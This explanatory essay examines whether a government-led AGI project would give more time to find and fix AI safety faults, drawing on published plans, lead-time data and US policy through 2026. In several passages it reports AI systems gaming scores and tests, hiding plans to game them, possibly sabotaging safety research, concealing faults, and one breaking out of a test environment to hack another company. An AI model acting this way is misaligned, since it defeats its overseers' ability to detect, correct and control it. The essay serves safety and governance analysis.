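# Government-Led AI Projects and the Time Left to Correct Safety Mistakes

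## What safety iteration time is and how to count it

Safety iteration time is the period in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can still find a fault, repair it and test the repair before an error becomes irreversible. The length of that period bears on who should build the most advanced AI. Competing private companies build most of it today. Some proposals would replace them with a single government project, often modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises the US Congress on China urged such a programme in 2024, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). A single project might give safety researchers more time by ending the race between companies, but it might also slow each repair or push a rival country into a race of its own.

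Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. A trained system is stored as model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible, since the risks then cross borders and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them.

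A lead is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. The usable lead is the part available for safety work, after allowing for theft, sabotage and a rival speeding up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralization, points out that the United States has to discount its lead over China by the chance that China steals the model weights.

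Loss of control is the main irreversible error in this literature. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition from that year's International AI Safety Report: one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A developer who can regain control at great cost still gets another attempt, but if regaining control is impossible, safety iteration time has run out, however much calendar time remains.

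### The safety cycle

Developers make AI systems safer largely by trial and correction. They train a system, look for bad behaviour, change the training and look again. No theory yet lets them reliably predict whether an attempt will produce a system that pursues the goals they intend, a property researchers call alignment.

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one version of the loop. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of data, then fine-tune it, or train it further towards the behaviour they want. At several points they audit it with many methods in parallel, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause in training logs and data, and perhaps run small experiments to check their explanation. They then rewind the fine-tuning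 as far as necessary, change it and train again. They continue monitoring after release, and return to diagnosis if they find a serious warning sign. A safety cycle is one full round of finding a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and testing the repair.

In a small example from its own work, Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found reward hacking on coding tasks, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it. A cycle can therefore detect a fault but only partly fix it.

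Cycles also vary widely in length. An easy repair, according to Anthropic, may only require redesigning one automatic scoring rule or dropping a batch of badly labelled data. In a hard case, each attempt may throw away a large part of an expensive training run. Automation could shorten the work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that developers already use AI systems for major parts of safety and oversight. It therefore lists ways to verify that these systems are trustworthy as a research priority.

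### A simple count

Three quantities are enough for a rough comparison between organizations. Let T be the time available before an error becomes irreversible, c the length of one safety cycle, and p the probability that a cycle catches and repairs a given fault. The number of cycles is then

n = T / c

and, if the cycles are independent of one another, the probability that the fault survives all of them is

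(1 − p)^n

This is bookkeeping introduced for the purpose of comparison, and it comes from no published model. The numbers that follow are invented too.

Suppose a private developer has four months, completes a cycle every month and catches the fault with probability 0.3 each time. The fault survives all four cycles with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Now suppose a secret state project has eight months. Security rules stretch each cycle to two months, and because fewer people examine the system, the chance of catching the fault in each cycle falls to 0.2. Despite having twice as long, the project also completes only four cycles, and the fault survives them with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%.

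| Invented case | T (months) | c (months) | p | Cycles | Fault survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 24% |
| Secret state project | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 41% |
| State project with slower cycles only | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 24% |
| State project with weaker detection only | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 17% |
| State project with the private developer's c and p | 8 | 1 | 0.3 | 8 | 6% |

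The secret project would need about 6.4 cycles, or roughly 13 months, to bring the risk down to 24%. In general, reaching a target probability q takes a time of c × ln(q) / ln(1 − p). The bottom row of the table shows the best case for a state project, in which consolidation doubles the time and harms nothing else. The surviving risk would then fall from 24% to 6%.

Ending the race between companies mainly increases T, while the reaction of rival states reduces T if it shrinks the usable lead. Secrecy affects all three quantities. It may protect T against theft, but it lengthens c because staff wait for clearances, and it lowers p because fewer researchers see the results. Whistleblowers and third-party evaluators (organizations outside the developer that test its systems) also affect p. Shared accident reports can raise p and shorten c, because a team may recognize a fault that someone else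 has already diagnosed. The authority to order a pause determines how much of T goes to safety.

The most obvious limit of the count is that time does nothing for safety if the developer spends it making the system more capable. If the secret project in the example spent half of its eight months on capabilities, it would complete two cycles, and the fault would have a 64% chance of surviving. Forethought considers this a real possibility because a project that a government founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

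The assumption of independence is also too optimistic. Developers reuse their tests, and each round of retraining against a test favours models that pass it, including those that still have the fault. Anthropic thinks that a developer with many different, excellent tests could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of rounds could select a model that evades them. So p falls as n rises, and a clean result after many failures is weaker evidence than a clean result at the start.

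Some faults may escape every test in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use, or gamed tests and learned to obscure their plans to game them. If a given fault has probability h of being invisible to all available tests, its probability of survival becomes h + (1 − h)(1 − p)^n. With h at 10%, the private developer's figure rises from 24% to 32% and the secret project's from 41% to 47%. Neither can get its figure below 10%, however long it works, unless it invents a new kind of test.

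A developer also cannot infer how dangerous a system is from its general ability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) evaluated 13 frontier models for misaligned motives, capabilities that would enable harm, and evasion of monitoring. Its measure of risk differed systematically between models, and capability alone did not explain the differences. T is just as hard to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it difficult to say at what threshold a model becomes so likely to undermine control that mandatory measures are justified, so a developer may not know how many cycles remain.

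### How many months safety plans assume

The best-known attempt to tie safety plans to months of lead time is *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It sorts scenarios by how much political will exists. The figures below come from an AI-generated abstract of the post in an online bibliography.

Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work during slow, controlled development. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time. Plan C relies on a leading company using its own lead of two to nine months to work on safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little institutional support and limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize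 power from people, ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

If a safety cycle takes one month, as in the invented example above, Plan C would leave room for two to nine cycles and Plan B for 12 to 36. Of the five plans, Plan B is closest to a government-led project, although a government could secure lead time without taking over any company. The risk figures are one researcher's judgement, and they do not isolate the effect of time, because the plans with more months also assume leaders who care more about the danger and spend more on it. A state project that gained two years of lead without that commitment would not be Greenblatt's Plan B.

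In a later roadmap, summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and a co-author widen the lead in Plan C to between one and 12 months. They also extend the plan to a case in which the US government regulates companies to reduce takeover risk as much as it can without losing to China or sabotaging China. They call misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even with a responsible developer in front, because the lead is too short to achieve a high degree of safety.

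Longer delays need an agreement with other countries. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that a few months are probably not enough because delays will add up. He said developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design.

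### Why the months near human-level AI count for most

An extra month matters more at some stages than at others. Forethought considers the period between human-level and superintelligent AI the crucial time to slow down or pause, because that is when AI first threatens humanity's existence and safety work is particularly valuable.

Greenblatt's roadmap gives a more detailed argument. Early systems are too weak to pose the gravest risks directly or to speed up safety research very much. Systems near human level can do much of that research, so a developer who slows down later gets more work done each month and can study models closer to the dangerous ones. By default, the roadmap calls for the leading company to pause once its systems can automate both AI development and continuing safety research. The company would then spend most of its lead during the pause making those systems trustworthy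 enough to take over managing further development. The roadmap accepts some risk of losing control before the pause in exchange for more time at the end.

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a vast number of human-level AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed could plausibly solve it in a few years, provided that they are aligned and not deceiving anyone. If they are misaligned, the extra cycles may be useless or harmful. Anthropic also warns that developers who trust a misaligned research system might not notice it sabotaging their safety work.

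### Whether iteration can work near superintelligence

Some researchers reject the premise that developers can reach safe superintelligence by correcting mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". On this view, a safety method's earlier successes come from systems that could not have killed everyone, and the method has to work the first time on one that can. A comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, because however smoothly capabilities grow, at some point failures change from ones people can learn from to ones nobody survives. Methods developed before that point would have to keep working after it.

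*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours into the feed lines during the 11-month flight, and that they exploded when the engine restarted. The fault developed under real flight conditions, when no one could reach the probe to repair it.

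The same essay quotes several people who think this picture undervalues ordinary experiments. Sam Marks objects that talk of a "first critical try" downplays what developers learn from non-critical tries. Joe Carlsmith similarly points out that people still learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe. Another reply is that AI systems may start to deceive before they can do it competently, which would give researchers some chances to catch and study the behaviour.

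Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous faults become visible early. Kokotajlo's interviewer raised the optimistic case that developers could learn from each failure and carry on, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that a capable, misaligned system might understand its situation and conceal the problem until concealment no longer mattered. In that case, developers would learn only about the faults that the system had not hidden.

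Anthropic's position lies between the camps. In the essay, Anthropic expects the loop to work for early AGI, at around the level of human experts, because such a system would struggle to evade half a dozen different kinds of test at once. For systems that reason much better than people, it expects both of its main assumptions to start failing. The loop might never produce a model that passes, and one that passes might still be misaligned. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that superintelligence would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare judges their thesis unproven because it depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds too little evidence to determine how the capabilities and tendencies of current models would scale into a risk of losing control.

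How a government-led project should use extra time depends on whether it can correct safety mistakes after they happen. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an international halt that could last decades. They give the risk of losing control the same high rating under a US national project as under lightly regulated private development. If they are right, a lead of a year or two helps only if the project uses it to stop, or to find a method that does not depend on correcting mistakes afterwards. If Anthropic is right about early AGI, the project could use the same year for the most important cycles of finding and correcting mistakes.

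Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that iteration may fail, since losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible. She proposes that a state project measure the difficulty of alignment from the start by tracking reward hacking, deception and users' success in getting around safeguards. Repairs that keep working as models grow would count as evidence that alignment is tractable. If the same faults resist repair, the project would have reason to stop before building a system whose failure could not be undone.

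## What has been proposed, and what governments have done so far

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on relations with China. In November 2024 the commission made 32 recommendations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and put a state AGI programme first. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, recommends that Congress set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be to win a race to AGI.

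It listed two actions for Congress. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority, and money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second was to direct the secretary of defence to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, suppliers must fill DX orders before orders with the lower DO rating, and both before ordinary commercial orders. The state project could therefore get chips and power equipment first, and commercial developers might have to wait.

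Neither action would nationalize a company. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, described the project to Axios in terms of contracts with AI companies. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was about scale and priority more than ownership. The commission went further on quantum technology, where it wanted the government to "vertically integrate" development and commercialization, with public investment at every stage from basic research to market.

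The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That second claim brings the definition close to superintelligence. A race to that goal would continue through the months near human-level AI, when Greenblatt and Forethought think a developer most needs to slow down. Neither action concerns safety testing.

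Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and the chapter's key findings support them. The commission found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, had an advantage in advanced chips. It described China as pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models", which do not amount to a national AGI programme. The commission did point to earlier state projects, including the one that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. That record suggests that China could organize a crash programme, but it does not establish that one had begun. The commission also listed the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's weaknesses, even though it advised Washington to direct a project of its own.

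The commission's later work on AI has dealt mostly with chips, data and the spread of Chinese models. In 2025 it called for a broad initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The first recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to merge several federal offices that handle export controls and sanctions into one agency, to deal with Chinese evasion.

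*Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working-group paper, raises a difficulty for any plan that relies on a lead in frontier models. Open models reduce the computing power that Chinese firms need to put AI to use. Those firms then collect data from factories, which helps them improve their systems. Even successful controls on training chips might not prevent China from gaining an advantage this way. An American project could therefore stay ahead in frontier models and still face a Chinese government that is, or believes it is, ahead in industry.

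The commission published its next annual report on 18 November 2026. It makes 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and its main subjects are AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The table of contents of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, citing CNBC, reports that the commission found the gap in computing power still significant, mainly because of US export restrictions. The commission also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The computing gap weakens the case for an emergency programme, but the remote access is a reason to treat the usable lead as shorter than the nominal one.

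### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a fuller argument for a government-led project in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028.

Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, he expects years of progress to fit into perhaps one year or less. The developer's systems would then have great military value. He thinks a start-up could not protect the model weights from Chinese intelligence services and should not make the decisions that follow, so he wants a government chain of command instead.

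Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relations with large defence contractors, or a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. He did not expect soldiers to take over offices in San Francisco. The companies might formally remain private, but the national security state would in practice run the work.

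He argues that a country one or two years ahead can use some of that lead to work on alignment during the most dangerous phase, whereas a country one or two months ahead has almost no time to spare. In terms of the earlier count, he wants the state to protect T so that the project has time for more safety cycles. This is probably the best argument for a state project, because it does not require officials to be better engineers than the companies' staff. They only need to keep the weights from being stolen and prevent domestic rivals from pushing the project to move faster.

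Aschenbrenner's proposal does require giving up some of the lead when the time comes. He treats the lead both as something the free world must preserve for its security and as time that can be used for safety work. Forethought worries that these two uses would compete in a project founded to beat China, and the project's structure doesn't determine how much lead is enough. Aschenbrenner's case also depends on China not speeding up in response.

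Nationalization also has supporters beyond those who worry about China. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes on national security, argued for it from the left in October 2026. An argument for public ownership can lead to the same institution without making its purpose to win a race. This matters for safety iteration time because the mission a legislature gives a project may affect its willingness to stop as much as its ownership does.

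### Degrees of state control

The term "government project" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who makes the decisions. Where the government is least involved, it buys AI and writes conditions into its contracts, or requires companies to get a licence before they train or release certain models. The companies still compete and decide what to build.

Soft nationalization goes further. The firms stay private, but the state takes control of key decisions, such as who may work on a model, how the company protects the weights, or whether it may release the model. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that as Washington's security concerns grew, it would be more likely to combine such controls than to take over the companies outright. If that is right, there may be no single vote on nationalization and no single date when it happens.

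A contractor consortium would bring the leading developers into one programme under government direction. The Manhattan Project worked partly this way. The government owned the sites, while the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford and the University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory. Full government ownership would make the developers' staff public employees, or at least make the state the developers' only shareholder.

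| Form | Who owns the developer | Who decides on training and release |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and licensing | Private investors | The company, within contract or licence terms |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors | The company, subject to state control of key decisions |
| Compulsion by order | Private investors | The state, for the matters that the order covers |
| Contractor consortium | Private firms, possibly on state-owned sites | A government programme office |
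| Full ownership | The state | Officials or managers whom they appoint |
| Multinational project | Member states | A joint governing body |

Multinational proposals are meant to remove the race between countries as well as the race between companies. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because many states pay for it and share its results. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" mean different things by the term. The European Commission used the comparison when it announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, but the plan was to fund large computing facilities for European researchers and companies to use. That increases the number of places where people can build advanced models.

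The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, is much stricter. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium would bar everyone else from doing so. If this worked, the consortium would have no rival and could run as many safety cycles as its members would fund. It would also need a way to detect secret projects, and agreement between governments that do not trust each other even on much smaller matters.

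Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, compared several of these models in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). They included a Manhattan Project for AGI, a CERN for AGI, Intelsat (the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s), and his own proposal, open global investment. Under his proposal, private companies would develop AGI within a framework of government regulation, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. His main argument for it is that it stays close to existing arrangements, so governments could adopt it quickly if AGI is near. Foreign shareholders would also have a stake in the leading company's success and perhaps less reason to race against it. However, the model leaves competing companies in place, and shareholders who expect a return may not welcome a long pause. A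 foreign government with a small stake in a company, such as 2%, would also not control its model weights.

### What American law allows

Congress could create most of these arrangements by statute. The legal disputes are mainly about how much a president can do without a new law.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most commonly cited statute. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that promote the national defence. This is the authority behind the DX rating. Title III covers financial support such as loans and purchase commitments. Title VII lets the government collect information from industry, and gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over approved voluntary agreements made for defence purposes. A consortium of AI developers might need that defence, because competitors who agree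 on what to build and when would otherwise risk an antitrust case.

President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in October 2023, when he ordered companies to report on the training and safety testing of very large models. The order did not require companies to build anything, and it gave the government no control over their work. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

It is much less clear whether the act could compel an AI company to train a new model or remove safeguards from an existing one. The government could argue that it was only buying an AI service and moving ahead of other customers. The company could reply that a version without safeguards is a different product. Under the priorities regulations, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. The courts have not settled how those rules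 apply to a model whose behaviour depends on how the developer trained it.

Seizure would face a higher barrier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress had authorized an earlier wartime takeover, under which the federal government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, while the owners kept their title and received compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the amount owed for the leading AI companies would be very large.

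Buying shares avoids some of these problems. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants the company was already due to receive. That set a precedent for stakes in technology companies, but Intel described the holding as passive, with no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the Treasury a share of the profits, but without further terms it would not give anyone in government the power to hold back a model.

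### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the federal programme whose language most resembles the commission's recommendation. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

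The mission is hard to describe as an AGI project. Its stated aim is faster progress in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology, and the order sets no goal of building AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. The companies supply tools and expertise but still train their own models in their own data centres, so the department does not control frontier development. The mission could still become the foundation for something larger, because the national laboratories have secure sites, staff with security clearances and long experience of classified computing. At its launch, though, it added a government programme to the commercial race and left the rest of that race in place.

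### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test so far of how much control the US government can take over a private AI developer was a dispute about the use of a model rather than its development. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses.

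Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude as a necessity, and also to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would have treated Claude as too dangerous for defence contractors to use. Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

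Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company would likely show the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different statute, while that case continued. The government had not carried out its threat to compel supply, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Defense Production Act authorizes such an order.

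Anthropic remained privately owned and continued to deal with the administration. It publicly welcomed an executive order on AI in June, and its representatives met White House officials again in December. The case complicates the hope that state control would allow more time for safety, because the government used its power to remove a developer's restrictions, and a company it owned outright could not have taken it to court.

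Around the beginning of March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on the social network X about his company's agreement. He wrote that he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not look very likely on the current course. The remark doesn't commit him to anything, but it is striking because he would lose his independence under such a project.

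### Early access and the White House Accord

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that expanded federal oversight of advanced models. Under the order, the government asks developers for about a month of access to models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic was already holding back its Mythos model from general release, giving access only to selected partners such as technology companies and banks.

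The two missing months matter. With the private developer's figures from the earlier invented example, a fault has a 70% chance of surviving one monthly cycle and a 34% chance of surviving three. Access alone does not complete a cycle, because the developer still has to repair what the testers find. A check before publication also comes too late for faults that do damage while a model is still inside the company.

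On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

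The companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for internal controls that check, among other things, whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways.
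- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These commitments leave training and release decisions with the companies. They could help each safety cycle catch more faults if the auditors are competent and have enough access. They don't directly lengthen the time available, because the signatories remain free to race. The timetable is fairly quick for corporate governance, but the first board review could come four months after the signing.

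### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On the day of the Accord, Trump had also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The American government therefore now uses the phrase to mean AI in general, including systems nowhere near superintelligence.

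The Force is a task force that coordinates federal policy and does not build AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not function as a research laboratory. Its other leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry.

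Trump gave the task force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. Counted from the announcement, that period ends at the beginning of February 2027. According to STL.News, the task force is also to look at how companies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The report could recommend more state control, but the instruction to work within existing powers suggests that the work on incidents will start modestly.

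Clayton's explanation of the mission comes close to Aschenbrenner's. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would better enable the government to address the risks, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a lead of many months, part of which the leader deliberately uses for safety work, and a country can be first by only a week. If the Force measures success only by whether the country is first, it has no reason to protect the months that safety researchers would want.

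The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The department will work with Clayton's group. This may help protect the usable lead from theft, and it can do so without changing who owns the companies.

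Governments have also influenced the industry informally. In November 2026 Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ruled out his return, then reinstated him after 11 days. The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Trump later said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back. The board's statement does not show that the government's input decided the matter. Still, a company whose chips most AI developers need had considered the government's wishes about its leadership without a licence, order or public shareholding.

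By early December 2026, Washington had contracts, early access, voluntary audits and considerable informal influence, but no government-led project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true by its deadline, the end of 2028. The November 2026 elections may affect its chances, because they produced new Democratic majorities in Congress, and a president would probably need their votes to fund a national AGI programme or seize a developer outright. Engadget also expects the new majorities to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration.

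## What merging the companies does to the commercial race

Competition shortens T, the time available before an error becomes irreversible, because a developer's rivals keep working while it stops to repair a fault. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. If A halts its capability work and B continues at its usual speed, B catches up after three months, so A loses first place if its repairs take longer than its lead. After that, further delay by A no longer postpones the next, more dangerous system, because B builds it with whatever testing B has chosen to do.

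A could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed it would keep its lead for six months, but it would still give up three months of progress, and its system would grow more capable during the repairs. A company in second place has no lead to use this way. Even the leader may feel pressure early, since customers and investors can leave before a rival has caught up.

A merger of A and B removes the domestic rival and leaves the nearest foreign one. Let d be the domestic gap and f the foreign gap, both in months. If f is larger than d, the leader can spend d months before the merger and f months after it, so the most a merger can add is

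f − d

If the nearest foreign developer is already closer than the nearest domestic one, a merger adds nothing.

In an invented example, the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and six months ahead of its nearest foreign one. Merging the domestic companies adds at most three months to the time available for correcting faults. With the monthly cycles and 0.3 chance of success from the earlier example, the probability that a fault survives falls from 34% after three cycles to 12% after six. Cycles twice as long would cancel this gain, as they did for the invented state project. If the merger leads the foreign rival to speed up and the gap shrinks to four months, the probability is 24%.

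The subtraction leaves out one benefit of a merger, that fewer developers have to catch serious faults. Suppose three companies each build a dangerous system, and each has a 24% chance of missing a serious fault. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one company misses its fault is 56%. The real figure would probably be lower, since the companies use similar methods and are likely to make similar mistakes. A single project would still have an advantage, whatever the gap with foreign developers.

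### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top-ranked model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for roughly a year. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

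Seven weeks may understate a company's lead, because companies also break their own records. Epoch AI lists the record scores among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI held the record for more than six months, with o1-mini and then o1, from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. OpenAI retook the record with o3 after 16 days, and later broke its own record with o3-pro.

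The scores give another estimate of the domestic gap. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the other three models trailed OpenAI's by the equivalent of two to four months of progress. This estimate is rough, because the uncertainty range around GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone covers almost 12 points, or ten months of progress.

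Epoch AI's comparison of countries gives the most direct figure for the foreign gap. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make several of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

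In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The lag was nearly seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

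A narrower lag between released models may not mean that China is about to catch up. In April 2026, two American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI's results do not show whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this does not prove that the gap widened after July.

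The choice of tests can affect the measured gap between AI models more than the passage of time does. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to improve its result by training for the tests.

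| Measure | Who is behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a model stays first on Epoch's index | The next model to take first place | About 1.6 |
| Epoch's index, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch's index, since January 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 on average |
| AISI's cyber tests, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 |
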